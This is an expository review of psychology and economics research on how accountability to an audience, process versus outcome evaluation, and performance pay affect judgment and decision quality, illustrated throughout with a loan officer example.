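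The students did not know their classmates' preferences, which usually encourages careful thought. Simonson proposes that they looked for a reason that would hold up whatever those preferences were. People can disagree about whether quality matters more than price, but they cannot deny that one beer matches another in quality and costs less. However, this does not show how the beer compares with its real competitor.

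Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because students who expected an evaluation took longer over the questionnaire, averaging 25.7 minutes against 23.0. In a separate study, Simonson had graduate students think aloud while choosing. Those who started without a clear preference and chose the option that beat the decoy tended to talk longer and consider both its advantages and disadvantages. They seem to have used the comparison with the decoy to break a tie after failing to decide in other ways.

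The option people find easiest to justify may differ from the one they consider safest from criticism. Simonson also studied middle options, which people choose more often because they lie between two extremes. Another 100 students thought choosing a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, and some described people who made such choices as "wishy washy". Expecting to justify a choice made middle options more attractive in a pilot study with 147 students, but the effect was not significant in the main study. The pressure in the main study may have been too weak, since students told to expect an evaluation rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.20 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.19 in the confidential group.

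*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) compared having to satisfy other people with having to satisfy oneself. In the first experiment, 62 business students chose between jobs. With no special instructions, 20 of 23 chose the job that a decoy favored. Among students who first read that they might come to regret their choice, 24 of 39 did so. In a second experiment with 242 participants, thoughts of regret again removed the decoy effect, while accountability to others did not reduce it and may have increased it.

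Connolly and colleagues conclude that people may consider a weak reason good enough for an outside audience even though they would reject it if they examined it for themselves. They urge caution about the first experiment because it was small and an unusually large share of the comparison group followed the decoy. If this explanation is right, asking a loan officer how she would feel if the loan failed might improve her reasoning more than asking her to write a paragraph for the file.

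People who want a defensible choice may also become too cautious, because caution is easy to explain afterwards even when a risk was worth taking. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites experiments in which people who were held accountable avoided risks and options with unknown odds rather indiscriminately.

### Advertising staff and their constituencies

Most of these experiments used students and audiences of strangers. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) tested staff from several advertising agencies, who knew very well whom they had to satisfy. In a simulated meeting, they gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether people expected to answer for their predictions.

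Accountable staff in the research and account departments, where supervisors tend to favour numbers and analysis, gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did. Accountable staff in the creative departments, where supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, gave it less weight than their unaccountable colleagues did. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", because people favoured the decision method their constituency approved of. No supervisor had told them which advertisements to prefer, so they could conform only in how they decided.

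This kind of conformity can be hard to notice because each person may sincerely believe she is being careful. It can also divide a group. If a manager asks everyone at a meeting to justify their views, the analysts may rely even more on data and the creative staff even more on intuition, which makes agreement harder.

The accountable professionals attended closely to the research, and when it was uninformative they relied more on their own judgment. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's personality task, by contrast, accountability brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. This may be because the advertising staff could expect their own departments to approve of how they had reached their predictions, while the students had no such reassurance. Brown's simulation did not test this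 explanation directly, because the departments it compared differ in training and temperament as well as in their audiences.

### Telling prudence from poor judgment

Agreeing with an audience is sensible if the audience knows more. Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applications correctly, her supervisor judges 85% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether to grant a loan, he is right about 71% of the time. If she has no further information, she should defer to him.

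But he may have asked for her opinion so that she could catch his mistakes. In 10.5% of all applications (0.15 × 0.70), he is wrong and she is right. If she always says what she expects him to say, he never hears about these cases. So deferring is reasonable when she makes the final decision alone, but harmful when her job is to provide an independent check.

Disagreeing can also do a person more harm than good. A loan officer who doubts her supervisor's view of restaurants may decide that one small loan is not worth an argument. That choice may be prudent for her career but lose the bank a good customer, so whether it is reasonable depends partly on whose interests we consider.

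In *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, Tetlock had managers evaluate scenarios that showed supposed biases and ways of coping with accountability. He raised the possibility that whether people see a fault or a sound practice depends on their politics. Independence can also lead to mistakes. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) points out that decision-makers in changing conditions can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them.

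The policy issues in the 1989 study had no right answers, so nobody can say whether moving towards the audience made people's opinions better or worse. An experiment could settle part of the dispute by using questions with known answers and varying the audience's knowledge separately from its power over the participant. If people conform because they think the audience may know better, they should move towards a well-informed audience even if it has no power over them, and should ignore a powerful audience that knows nothing. If they move just as far towards the powerful but ignorant audience, they are protecting themselves.

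The experimenters could then ask for the same judgments again, anonymously and with payment for accuracy. People who returned to their earlier answers had only been telling the audience what it wanted to hear, while those who kept their new answers had probably come to believe them. The experimenters could check those new answers against the known correct ones.

Studies of escalation need a different comparison, because continuing with a troubled project is sometimes the best choice. An experimenter could give the restaurant's file to a second loan officer who had no part in the original loan, with the same information and the same supervisor. If the second officer would also lend the extra $20,000, the first officer's decision may have been sound. If new officers regularly refuse loans that the original officers approve, the original officers are probably defending their earlier decisions.

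## Is it better to answer for the process or for the outcome?

A loan officer may keep lending to a failing restaurant because her supervisor judges her by whether her borrowers repay. If he judged her by how she reached each decision, she could admit the first loan had failed and show that she was right to refuse a second. Many psychologists have therefore preferred process accountability to outcome accountability.

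*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual worry that people who must answer for outcomes they only partly control may become anxious, cling to money already spent and think in simpler ways. They also get no guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who compared process and outcome accountability in 1996, likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

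### The early evidence for process accountability

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to stop putting money into a losing project. Three worked best: making bad results less threatening, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of the outcome. Participants accountable for their process committed fewer further resources to the project than those accountable for the outcome.

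FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and their second held participants more strongly accountable. Neither process nor outcome accountability affected escalation in either experiment.

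Some of the same researchers had a similar result with loss aversion, the tendency to avoid losses even when a gamble is worth taking. An earlier study had found that accountability reduced it. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments to learn which kind of accountability was responsible, and found no effect of either kind.

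Siegel-Jacobs and Yates studied probability judgments about other people's attitudes. They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Suppose five of ten statements are true. A person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Someone who gives 90% to each true statement and 60% to each false one discriminates perfectly, but her probabilities for the false ones are far too high.

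Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability improved only calibration in the first of these experiments and only discrimination in the second. Overall, judgments were no more accurate than with no accountability. People held accountable for their process also used irrelevant information more often, much like the students in Tetlock and Boettger's grade predictions.

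Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, reports that people held accountable for their process in the 1996 study did judge more accurately than those held accountable for outcomes. The two summaries are compatible if outcome accountability lowered accuracy and process accountability left it roughly unchanged. In that case, the study is better evidence that outcome accountability harms judgment than that process accountability improves it.

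Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability does harm by causing stress, because people feel they have less control over whether they succeed. That is plausible, but Sluga found only one study that had measured stress under both process and outcome accountability. In that study, by Häusser and colleagues, stress levels were similar.

### Adding up cues and remembering cases

The benefit of process accountability may also depend on the kind of judgment. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared tasks in which people can add up separate clues with tasks in which the clues interact. Participants predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers from visible features such as colour and size.

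Suppose every phone starts with 2 popularity points, being blue adds 3 and being small adds 1. A small blue phone then scores 6, a large blue one 5, a small red one 3 and a large red one 2. Someone who works out how many points each feature adds can predict any phone's popularity by adding them up.

Now suppose that customers like small phones to be blue and large phones to be red. Small blue and large red phones score 6, while large blue and small red phones score 2. Blue and red phones both average 4 points, as do small and large ones, so a person who judges colour and size separately will conclude that neither matters. She would do better to remember how similar phones sold.

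In three studies, people who answered for their process judged more accurately than people who answered for their outcomes when each feature contributed separately to the correct answer, but not when the effect of one feature depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to explain a judgment improves the analysis of separate clues but not memory of past cases. Analysis is also easier to explain than a resemblance to a past case. A loan officer can tell her supervisor that she gave income twice the weight of age, but saying that an applicant reminds her of a bakery that failed is a weak justification, even if the resemblance is a good guide.

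Sluga repeated the additive phone task with students from the same participant pool. Process accountability was again associated with smaller errors, but the effect was about half the original size, and the range of plausible effects included zero. Sluga also asked participants how confident they were in their predictions, and did not find the better probability judgments that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had reported under process accountability.

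Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability instead of with outcome accountability. Their participants learned to estimate how toxic cartoon bugs were from four features, such as leg length and number of spots, each with a value from 0 to 5. In the additive version, which 110 people did, toxicity was

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄.

One more unit of the first feature always adds 4 to toxicity, whatever the rest of the bug looks like. In the interacting version, which 144 people did, toxicity was

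y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5.

Here, one more unit of the first feature adds (4 + 2x₂x₃) / 8.5. That is about 0.5 if the second and third features are both 0, and about 6.4 if both are 5.

The accountable group had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. Hoffmann and colleagues expected this to help in the additive task and to hurt in the interacting one, by drawing people away from their memory of earlier bugs. The analysis favoured no real difference in either task. In the final test, the typical error in the additive task was 6.2 points with explanations and 5.8 without, and in the interacting task it was 6.2 with and 5.5 without. People became slightly less confident just after explaining a judgment. Those who gave better explanations did not make better judgments.

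Outcome accountability may have made people's judgments worse in the earlier studies, making process accountability look good by comparison. However, Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy, so even their comparison group had a reason to care about results. The demand for reasons may also have been too mild, since it applied to fewer than one in ten judgments and involved no face-to-face questioning.

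### A ten-month forecasting tournament

These experiments were short, and the experimenters already knew the right answers. From August 2014 to June 2015, Chang and colleagues tested accountability on questions that nobody could yet answer, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could revise a forecast until the question closed. Of the volunteers, 78% were men and 94% had completed four years of higher education.

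The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, and to work alone or in teams. All the volunteers first took a 90-minute online course that taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, search for information, update their forecasts and study their mistakes.

Outcome-accountable forecasters then heard that only accuracy counted, however they achieved it. They received accuracy scores whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100 for the quality of their work. Half of it was based on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament: the number of forecasts made per question, links cited, news stories opened and explanatory comments written. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment,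 who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course. Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that an election will take place on time, and therefore 25% that it won't. If it does, her score is

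(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

If it doesn't, her score is

(0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125.

Under this scoring rule, where lower is better, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 75% and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she says 100%, she can expect to score 0 three times in four and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 0.5. Saying 50% also gives her 0.5. The researchers scored each forecast for every day it stood, so people gained by being right early.

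To compare the regimes, Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also recorded how often the trained raters changed their own forecasts after reading a participant's explanation.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Explanations that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
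| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome and hybrid groups were significantly more accurate than the process group. The outcome group beat the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. On a question with two possible answers, that is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 63% chance and giving it 59%.

A separate comparison suggests that accountability itself helped more. Forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same questions. But Chang and colleagues warn that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training, although this probably matters little because outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without training as with it. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, which is a more serious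 problem because the comparison cannot separate the effect of accountability from the effect of learning how forecasts turned out.

The advantage of outcome accountability over process accountability grew over time. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. The gap between the group averages also widened while a question was open, as news came in. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to have an early advantage, because established guidelines protect beginners from common errors, but they found none. Individual hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

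Dropout probably doesn't explain the result. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. If the least committed forecasters left first, their departure should have helped the process group's scores.

Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Explanations from the process group led to about 106 changed forecasts per 1,000 readings, compared with about 82 for the outcome group. Changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, and the average improvement was the same for both groups' explanations. The process group's explanations were therefore more persuasive but not more informative. Readers still benefited from them because they acted on good information more often.

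The process group's lower forecasting accuracy is harder to explain. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, and only the process and hybrid groups earned points for using them well. Chang and colleagues suggest that process-accountable people monitored their thinking too closely and stayed with standard practice, while outcome-accountable people were free to try different approaches and keep what worked. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

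Feedback may be a simpler explanation. Outcome-accountable forecasters regularly saw their accuracy scores, while process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but did not get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. Giving a process group the same accuracy scores, with no consequences attached, would show how much of the gap came from feedback. The hybrid group's results fit this explanation, since its members saw their accuracy scores and did nearly as well as the outcome group.

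### Luck and checklists

The usual objection to outcome accountability is that good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose one loan officer picks borrowers who each have a 10% chance of default, and a colleague picks borrowers with a 20% chance. If each makes ten loans and the defaults are independent, the better officer has about a 38% chance of ending up with at least as many defaults as her colleague. A supervisor who goes by results would then rank them equally or reward the wrong one. If each makes 200 loans, the chance falls below 1%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many results the supervisor can count and how long he has to wait for them, which may be years for loans.

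People may also learn the wrong lesson from noisy results, for example by giving up a sound method after a run of bad luck. The tournament forecasters had some protection against this because they faced many questions with clear answers, but someone who approves three large mergers in a career lacks that protection.

Process accountability protects people from bad luck, but they can satisfy it without thinking. If a bank requires its officers to record three risks for every loan, they may record the same three each time. Following the rules is also safe for an officer, because she can say after a default that she did everything the bank asked. She can conform in this way without knowing her supervisor's opinions, because she knows from the rules what will win approval.

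Once people earn points for a behaviour, it may also stop indicating good judgment. In the earlier tournament years, forecasters who cited many sources may have done so out of curiosity, which rewarding citations doesn't create. The researchers reduced this risk by not telling forecasters exactly which behaviours they counted. An employer would find it hard to keep such a standard secret for long, and staff might reasonably object to the secrecy.

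Rules can also be wrong for the task. In laboratory studies, people accountable for their process usually perform better, but Sluga notes that people accountable for outcomes did better when experimenters imposed a method that did not suit the problem. Outcome measures have a similar weakness when they poorly reflect what the organisation wants. For example, a loan officer who answers only for defaults can achieve a perfect record by refusing almost every applicant.

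### Which tasks suit which regime

Process accountability makes most sense when results are rare, late or mostly a matter of luck, and when people already know what good practice looks like. It also suits work in which colleagues depend on each other's reasoning, as when a case passes from one officer to another. The laboratory evidence that it improves accuracy is strongest for stable tasks with clues whose effects add together, but even there the effect may be small. Such tasks may not need a human judge at all. Chang and colleagues point out that the more precisely managers can define a good process, the easier it is to hand the job to an algorithm.

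Outcome accountability suits people who make many similar judgments, soon learn how each one turned out, and work in conditions that change faster than the guidelines. It may also suit problems that need an unexpected idea. Sluga cites experiments by Eskenazi in which people held accountable for their process did worse at finding a word that links several others than people who weren't held accountable at all. The experiments did not test whether outcome accountability would have been better.

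Few organisations have to choose between process and outcome accountability, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, describes most real systems as hybrids. In the tournament, the hybrid group was slightly less accurate than the outcome group and wrote explanations almost as persuasive as the process group's. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of process and outcome, and the best balance probably depends on how soon reliable results arrive. A bank could review an officer's reasoning while her loans are new, then give more weight to her loans' repayment record once she has made enough of them for luck to even out.

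## How much does paying for accuracy improve thinking?

A bank that judges a loan officer by whether her borrowers repay their loans could also pay her more when they do. She would then have a reason to be right that does not depend on her supervisor's opinions or on how well she explains herself.

Many economists have expected paying for accuracy to improve thinking a great deal. Vernon Smith, a pioneer of experimental economics, argued in 1976 that imaginary profits are a weak and erratic reward, easily outweighed by the effort of earning them. The game theorist Robert Aumann complained in 1990 about experiments on people "paid off by pittances". If people made mistakes in the laboratory because they had little to gain, they might avoid the same mistakes when choosing a mortgage or approving a merger. Psychologists doubted that money could make someone discover a rule of probability on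 the spot.

The economists' view shaped what their journals published. Camerer and Hogarth searched the issues of the *American Economic Review* published from 1970 to 1997 and found no experiment without performance pay.

### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies and found that, most often, pay did not change average performance. It helped most often when people could do better simply by concentrating or persisting, as in memorising items, coding data or keeping track of past results to predict the next one. In a few tasks it made performance worse.

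One of the tasks that responded to pay was betting on which of two lights would come on. Suppose the red light comes on 60% of the time, at random, and the green light 40%. Someone who always bets on red is right 60% of the time. Many people instead bet on red about 60% of the time, which makes them right in only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases. With higher pay, people bet on red more often. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets because the task is boring, and that money persuades them to put up with the boredom. If so, pay improved the results without any deeper thought.

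Paying people a small amount instead of nothing changed average behaviour more often than raising a modest payment did. Higher pay also tended to make answers less scattered, even when the average stayed the same, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. Reducing carelessness can matter to an organisation because one careless loan officer can lose more money than several careful ones earn.

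Payment can also change what people say without improving how they think, much as an audience can. In one study, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did so when they had to spend real money.

Other reviewers found a similar pattern across tasks. *Reducing cheap talk?*, a paper on how pay affects people's judgments of their own memory, cites Bonner and colleagues' review of 131 experiments, which found that pay was less likely to help with judgments and choices than with memory, clerical work or watching for errors. Camerer and Hogarth summarise a review by Jenkins and colleagues, who found 47 studies in applied psychology. Forty-one measured how much people produced, usually in clerical tasks, and most of these found that pay increased output. Only six measured quality, and they found weak effects.

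Camerer and Hogarth warn that they did not choose their 74 studies at random. They also counted results instead of combining them statistically, so several small studies could each have missed a real but modest improvement.

### Skill as capital

Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to production in a factory. Effort is the labour and skill is the capital it works with, so they call skill "cognitive capital".

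Skill can replace a great deal of effort. A traveller who must cross four regions, stopping in one of three towns in each, has 3⁴ = 81 possible routes. She could find the cheapest by adding up the cost of every route. If she knows a better method, she can work backwards from the destination, noting the cheapest way onward from each town, and compare only 30 options. With ten regions there are 59,049 routes, but working backwards takes only 84 comparisons. A bonus might persuade someone to check 81 routes, but it won't get her through 59,049, and she still won't know the better method.

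Skills are often tied to the task in which people learned them. Kagel and Levin studied auctions for an item of uncertain value, where the bidder who overestimates the value most tends to win. In auctions with three bidders, people gradually learned to bid less. With six bidders, the highest estimate is likely to be even further off, so they should have lowered their bids again. They raised them instead, having learned what to do with three bidders but not why it worked.

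A familiar setting can help people use skills they already have. Eger and Dickhaut gave accounting students a probability problem in either abstract or accounting terms. The accounting version improved their answers about as much as higher pay did.

Camerer and Hogarth point out that experiments may understate how much pay can improve performance in a job, because participants have so little time to build skill. A loan officer who expects a bonus every year has time to take a course or ask a colleague for advice.

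### A month's income for a correct answer

Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated experiment in which people broke a principle of rational choice at low stakes and followed it at high ones. But few researchers had offered large sums for avoiding well-known biases. The economist Richard Thaler wrote in 1986 that critics often dismissed such biases by saying "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and noted that this claim was testable.

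Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of bonuses on 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for amounts that were very large by local standards. The standard bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), and the high bonus was 13,000 shillings (about $130). The median participant's income was about $120 a month.

Each student first answered two questions about one bias for a flat fee. They then learned that they could earn a bonus for correct answers, and answered two questions about a different bias. Each session was randomly assigned either the standard bonus or the high one. Only one of the two later questions, chosen at random, counted for payment, so each correct answer was worth half the bonus on average. At the high level, that was still more than half a month's income.

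The researchers studied four biases, including base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. In one version of a question testing this bias, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. Students had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

The answer is easier to see with 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't, about 95 test positive. So 103 women have positive results, and the share of them with cancer is

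8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%.

People usually give a much higher figure. Someone who ignores the base rate altogether answers 80%, because the test detects 80% of cancers. The test is fairly accurate, but so few women have cancer that most positive results come from healthy women.

The second bias concerned testing a rule. Students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. They had to choose which cards to turn over to check whether every even-numbered card was green on the back. The right choice is 8 and brown, since an even number behind the brown card would break the rule. Many people choose green, although nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

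The third was trusting a first intuition, measured with two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10, which would make the bat cost 110 and the pair 120.

The fourth was anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences an estimate. Each student generated a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, then estimated it.

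There were six tasks because base-rate neglect and rule-testing each came in an abstract and a more intuitive version. The intuitive mammogram question gave numbers of women instead of percentages and included a diagram. In the intuitive card task, participants chose which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

### More thinking, few more correct answers

Students spent about as long on the questions with the standard bonus as with no bonus. With the high bonus, they spent 39% longer than with the standard bonus, or about 72 more seconds per question. The table shows five of the six tasks, with averages calculated from Enke and colleagues' reported estimates.

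| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 bonus | Seconds per question, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Rule-testing, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Rule-testing, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

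Only the improvement of about 10 points on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, which is not in the table, raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised people's estimates by about 5, whichever bonus they could earn. Even with more than a month's income at stake, students got roughly 40% to 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

The evidence against a benefit is stronger for abstract tasks than for intuitive versions of them. Enke and colleagues could rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks. On the intuitive versions, the true improvement could have been as large as 14 points for rule-testing and 18 for base rates. High stakes may therefore help somewhat when a problem is presented in a form people find natural.

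The comparison between a bonus and no bonus is less reliable, because the questions without a bonus always came first. With every task except anchoring combined, students did about 3 points better with the standard bonus than without one. The bonus may have motivated them, or they may just have been more settled after the first two questions. The order does not affect the comparison between the two bonuses.

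The experiment also provides little evidence about any individual, because each person answered only four questions, and only two of them carried a bonus. It did not test what would happen if people faced the same kind of problem for weeks and learned from their results, as a loan officer might.

Lack of interest in the money probably does not explain the results. About two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of the bonus, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at answers for which students remembered the bonus correctly. It is harder to rule out that such a large bonus made some students nervous, which could have hidden part of the benefit of thinking longer.

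Specialists had expected the bonuses to improve performance more than they did. The researchers told 45 academics, mostly experimental economists, and 23 Harvard students how people had performed without a bonus, then asked them to predict performance with a standard bonus and a high one, offering $100 to the most accurate forecaster. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the high one. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but 56% of their predictions fell outside the range the data supported, and nine in ten of those were too optimistic. They did worst on abstract base rates, where only 24% of predictions fell within the range.

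### Missing effort or missing skill

Enke and colleagues think most students lacked the right approach to the problems, more than the willingness to work on them. The Cognitive Reflection Test fits this explanation because its tempting answers are easy to disprove. Adding the prices of the bat and the ball shows that 10 shillings is wrong. A student who thinks a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer has no such check, so she can reread the question for five minutes and reach 80% again by the same reasoning.

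Response times also suggest that effort alone did little to improve accuracy. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about 1 percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. This correlation may understate the benefit of thinking longer, since people tend to spend more time on problems they find difficult.

If the figure is roughly right, however, it explains why only the high bonus made students slow down. An income of $120 for 160 hours of work comes to 1.25 cents a minute. With the standard bonus, an extra minute of thought was worth about

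0.01 × $1.30 / 2 = 0.65 cents,

which is less than the time was worth. With the high bonus, it was worth 65 cents. At that rate, students should have gone on thinking for much longer than they did, and they had time, because nobody used the full 100 minutes allowed. Perhaps they had run out of ideas.

Students may also have believed that they had already found the answer. They were about equally confident at every level of payment, and on the reflection and card tasks they rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average. Enke and colleagues suggest that students may have realised their extra effort was not helping, or may have been so sure of their first answer that they saw little to gain from doubting it. Telling some students that their first answer was wrong, and letting them try again for the same bonus, would help separate these explanations.

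Paying some people and teaching others is a more direct way to compare effort with skill, but experimenters have sometimes accidentally done both to the same group. In one study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, paid students judged probabilities more accurately than unpaid ones, with average errors of 0.04 against 0.07. But only the paid students had heard how the scoring worked, so the explanation may have helped them more than the money did.

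Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested pay and instruction separately. Participants played doctors who saw 30 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. For each patient, they decided whether to give an untested medicine, then saw whether the patient recovered. About 70% recovered with or without it, so the medicine did nothing. At the end, participants rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. People usually rate such a medicine as somewhat effective, partly because they treat most patients and rarely see what happens without treatment.

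In the first two experiments, with about 200 people each, some participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 on top of a £1 fee. They lost 2 pence of the bonus for every point by which they overrated the medicine, so a rating of 60 left them with a bonus of 80 pence. The bonus made no detectable difference, whether participants heard about it before treating any patients or only before giving their rating. The researchers call this moderate evidence that the bonus had no effect.

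In a third experiment, with 200 people and no bonus, some participants read about the common mistake and how to avoid it by comparing recovery with and without the medicine. They gave the medicine to fewer patients than the others did and rated it as less effective. Vinas and colleagues admit that these participants were also told to find out whether the medicine worked, while the others were trying to cure as many patients as possible. This difference in goals may have helped as much as the advice did. The benefit was clear only among people who believed they had plenty of money for medicine, who otherwise tended to treat nearly everyone.

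A loan officer similarly sees which of her borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants she refused would have. A bonus for accuracy gives her no way to find out. She would have to notice the gap herself or have someone point it out.

### Small improvements across many studies

The only clear improvement in Nairobi was on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and larger collections of results for that test conflict on whether pay helps. *Cognitive reflection test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2019) combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that money made no difference.

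Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, first looked only at studies that directly compared paid and unpaid people, with 2,836 participants in total. Pay improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average paid person would score higher than about 58% of unpaid people. They then re-examined the larger collection and found that, among studies that used monetary incentives, both the presence of payment and its size were related to better scores.

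The direct comparisons deserve more weight because studies that pay participants may differ from studies that don't in many other ways, such as whom they recruit and when they give the test, and those differences can hide a small effect. In Nairobi, students scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher on the test with the high bonus than with the standard one, which is compatible with this estimate, but the high bonus was a hundred times as large. Pay probably reduces reliance on first intuitions a little, and many single experiments have been too small to detect the effect.

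### Tasks in which trying harder works

Some of the clearest evidence about which tasks respond to pay comes from crowdwork, in which people do short online tasks for small fees. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) call a task "effort-responsive" if people can do it better by working harder. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus.

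Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes. They may have been trying to avoid rejection, since clients on the platform can reject poor work and pay nothing. To test this, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic fee. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Many workers on a flat fee had apparently been working to avoid rejection. Experiments that compare a bonus with a flat fee may therefore understate the effect of performance pay, because people on the flat fee may already believe that their pay depends on quality.

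Ho and colleagues also compared four different tasks. Performance pay improved quality only in the tasks where workers who spent longer did better. They suggest testing a task before offering a bonus for it, by having some people do it and checking whether those who take more time produce better work. By this test, most of the Nairobi problems were poor candidates for a bonus.

The bonus still has to be large enough to notice. Ho and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30 did little. But Yin, Chen and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that changing the size of a bonus affected neither the quality of work nor workers' effort. Their smallest bonus was already four times the basic fee, so it may have brought out all the effort workers were willing to give. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide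 to designing payments in studies of decisions made with AI, also cautions that simply offering a large bonus may not improve the work.

Pay affects how much people do more reliably than how well they think. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* reports a large experiment in which performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work, while setting specific goals changed neither quantity nor quality.

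In experiments from *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people answered 63% of questions correctly with a low incentive and 69% with a high one. Spending ten more seconds on a question was associated with an increase of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy, about the same as the gain from ten rounds of practice. In Nairobi, an extra minute was associated with an increase of about 1 percentage point.

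The extra time accounted for only part of the improvement in the attention task. People with the high incentive were slightly more accurate even when they took equally long, perhaps because they concentrated harder. In *Contributions of the basolateral amygdala and nucleus accumbens* (2026), a small study of mental control, participants also made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, and they were no slower. Measuring effort by response time alone would therefore miss some of the effect of pay.

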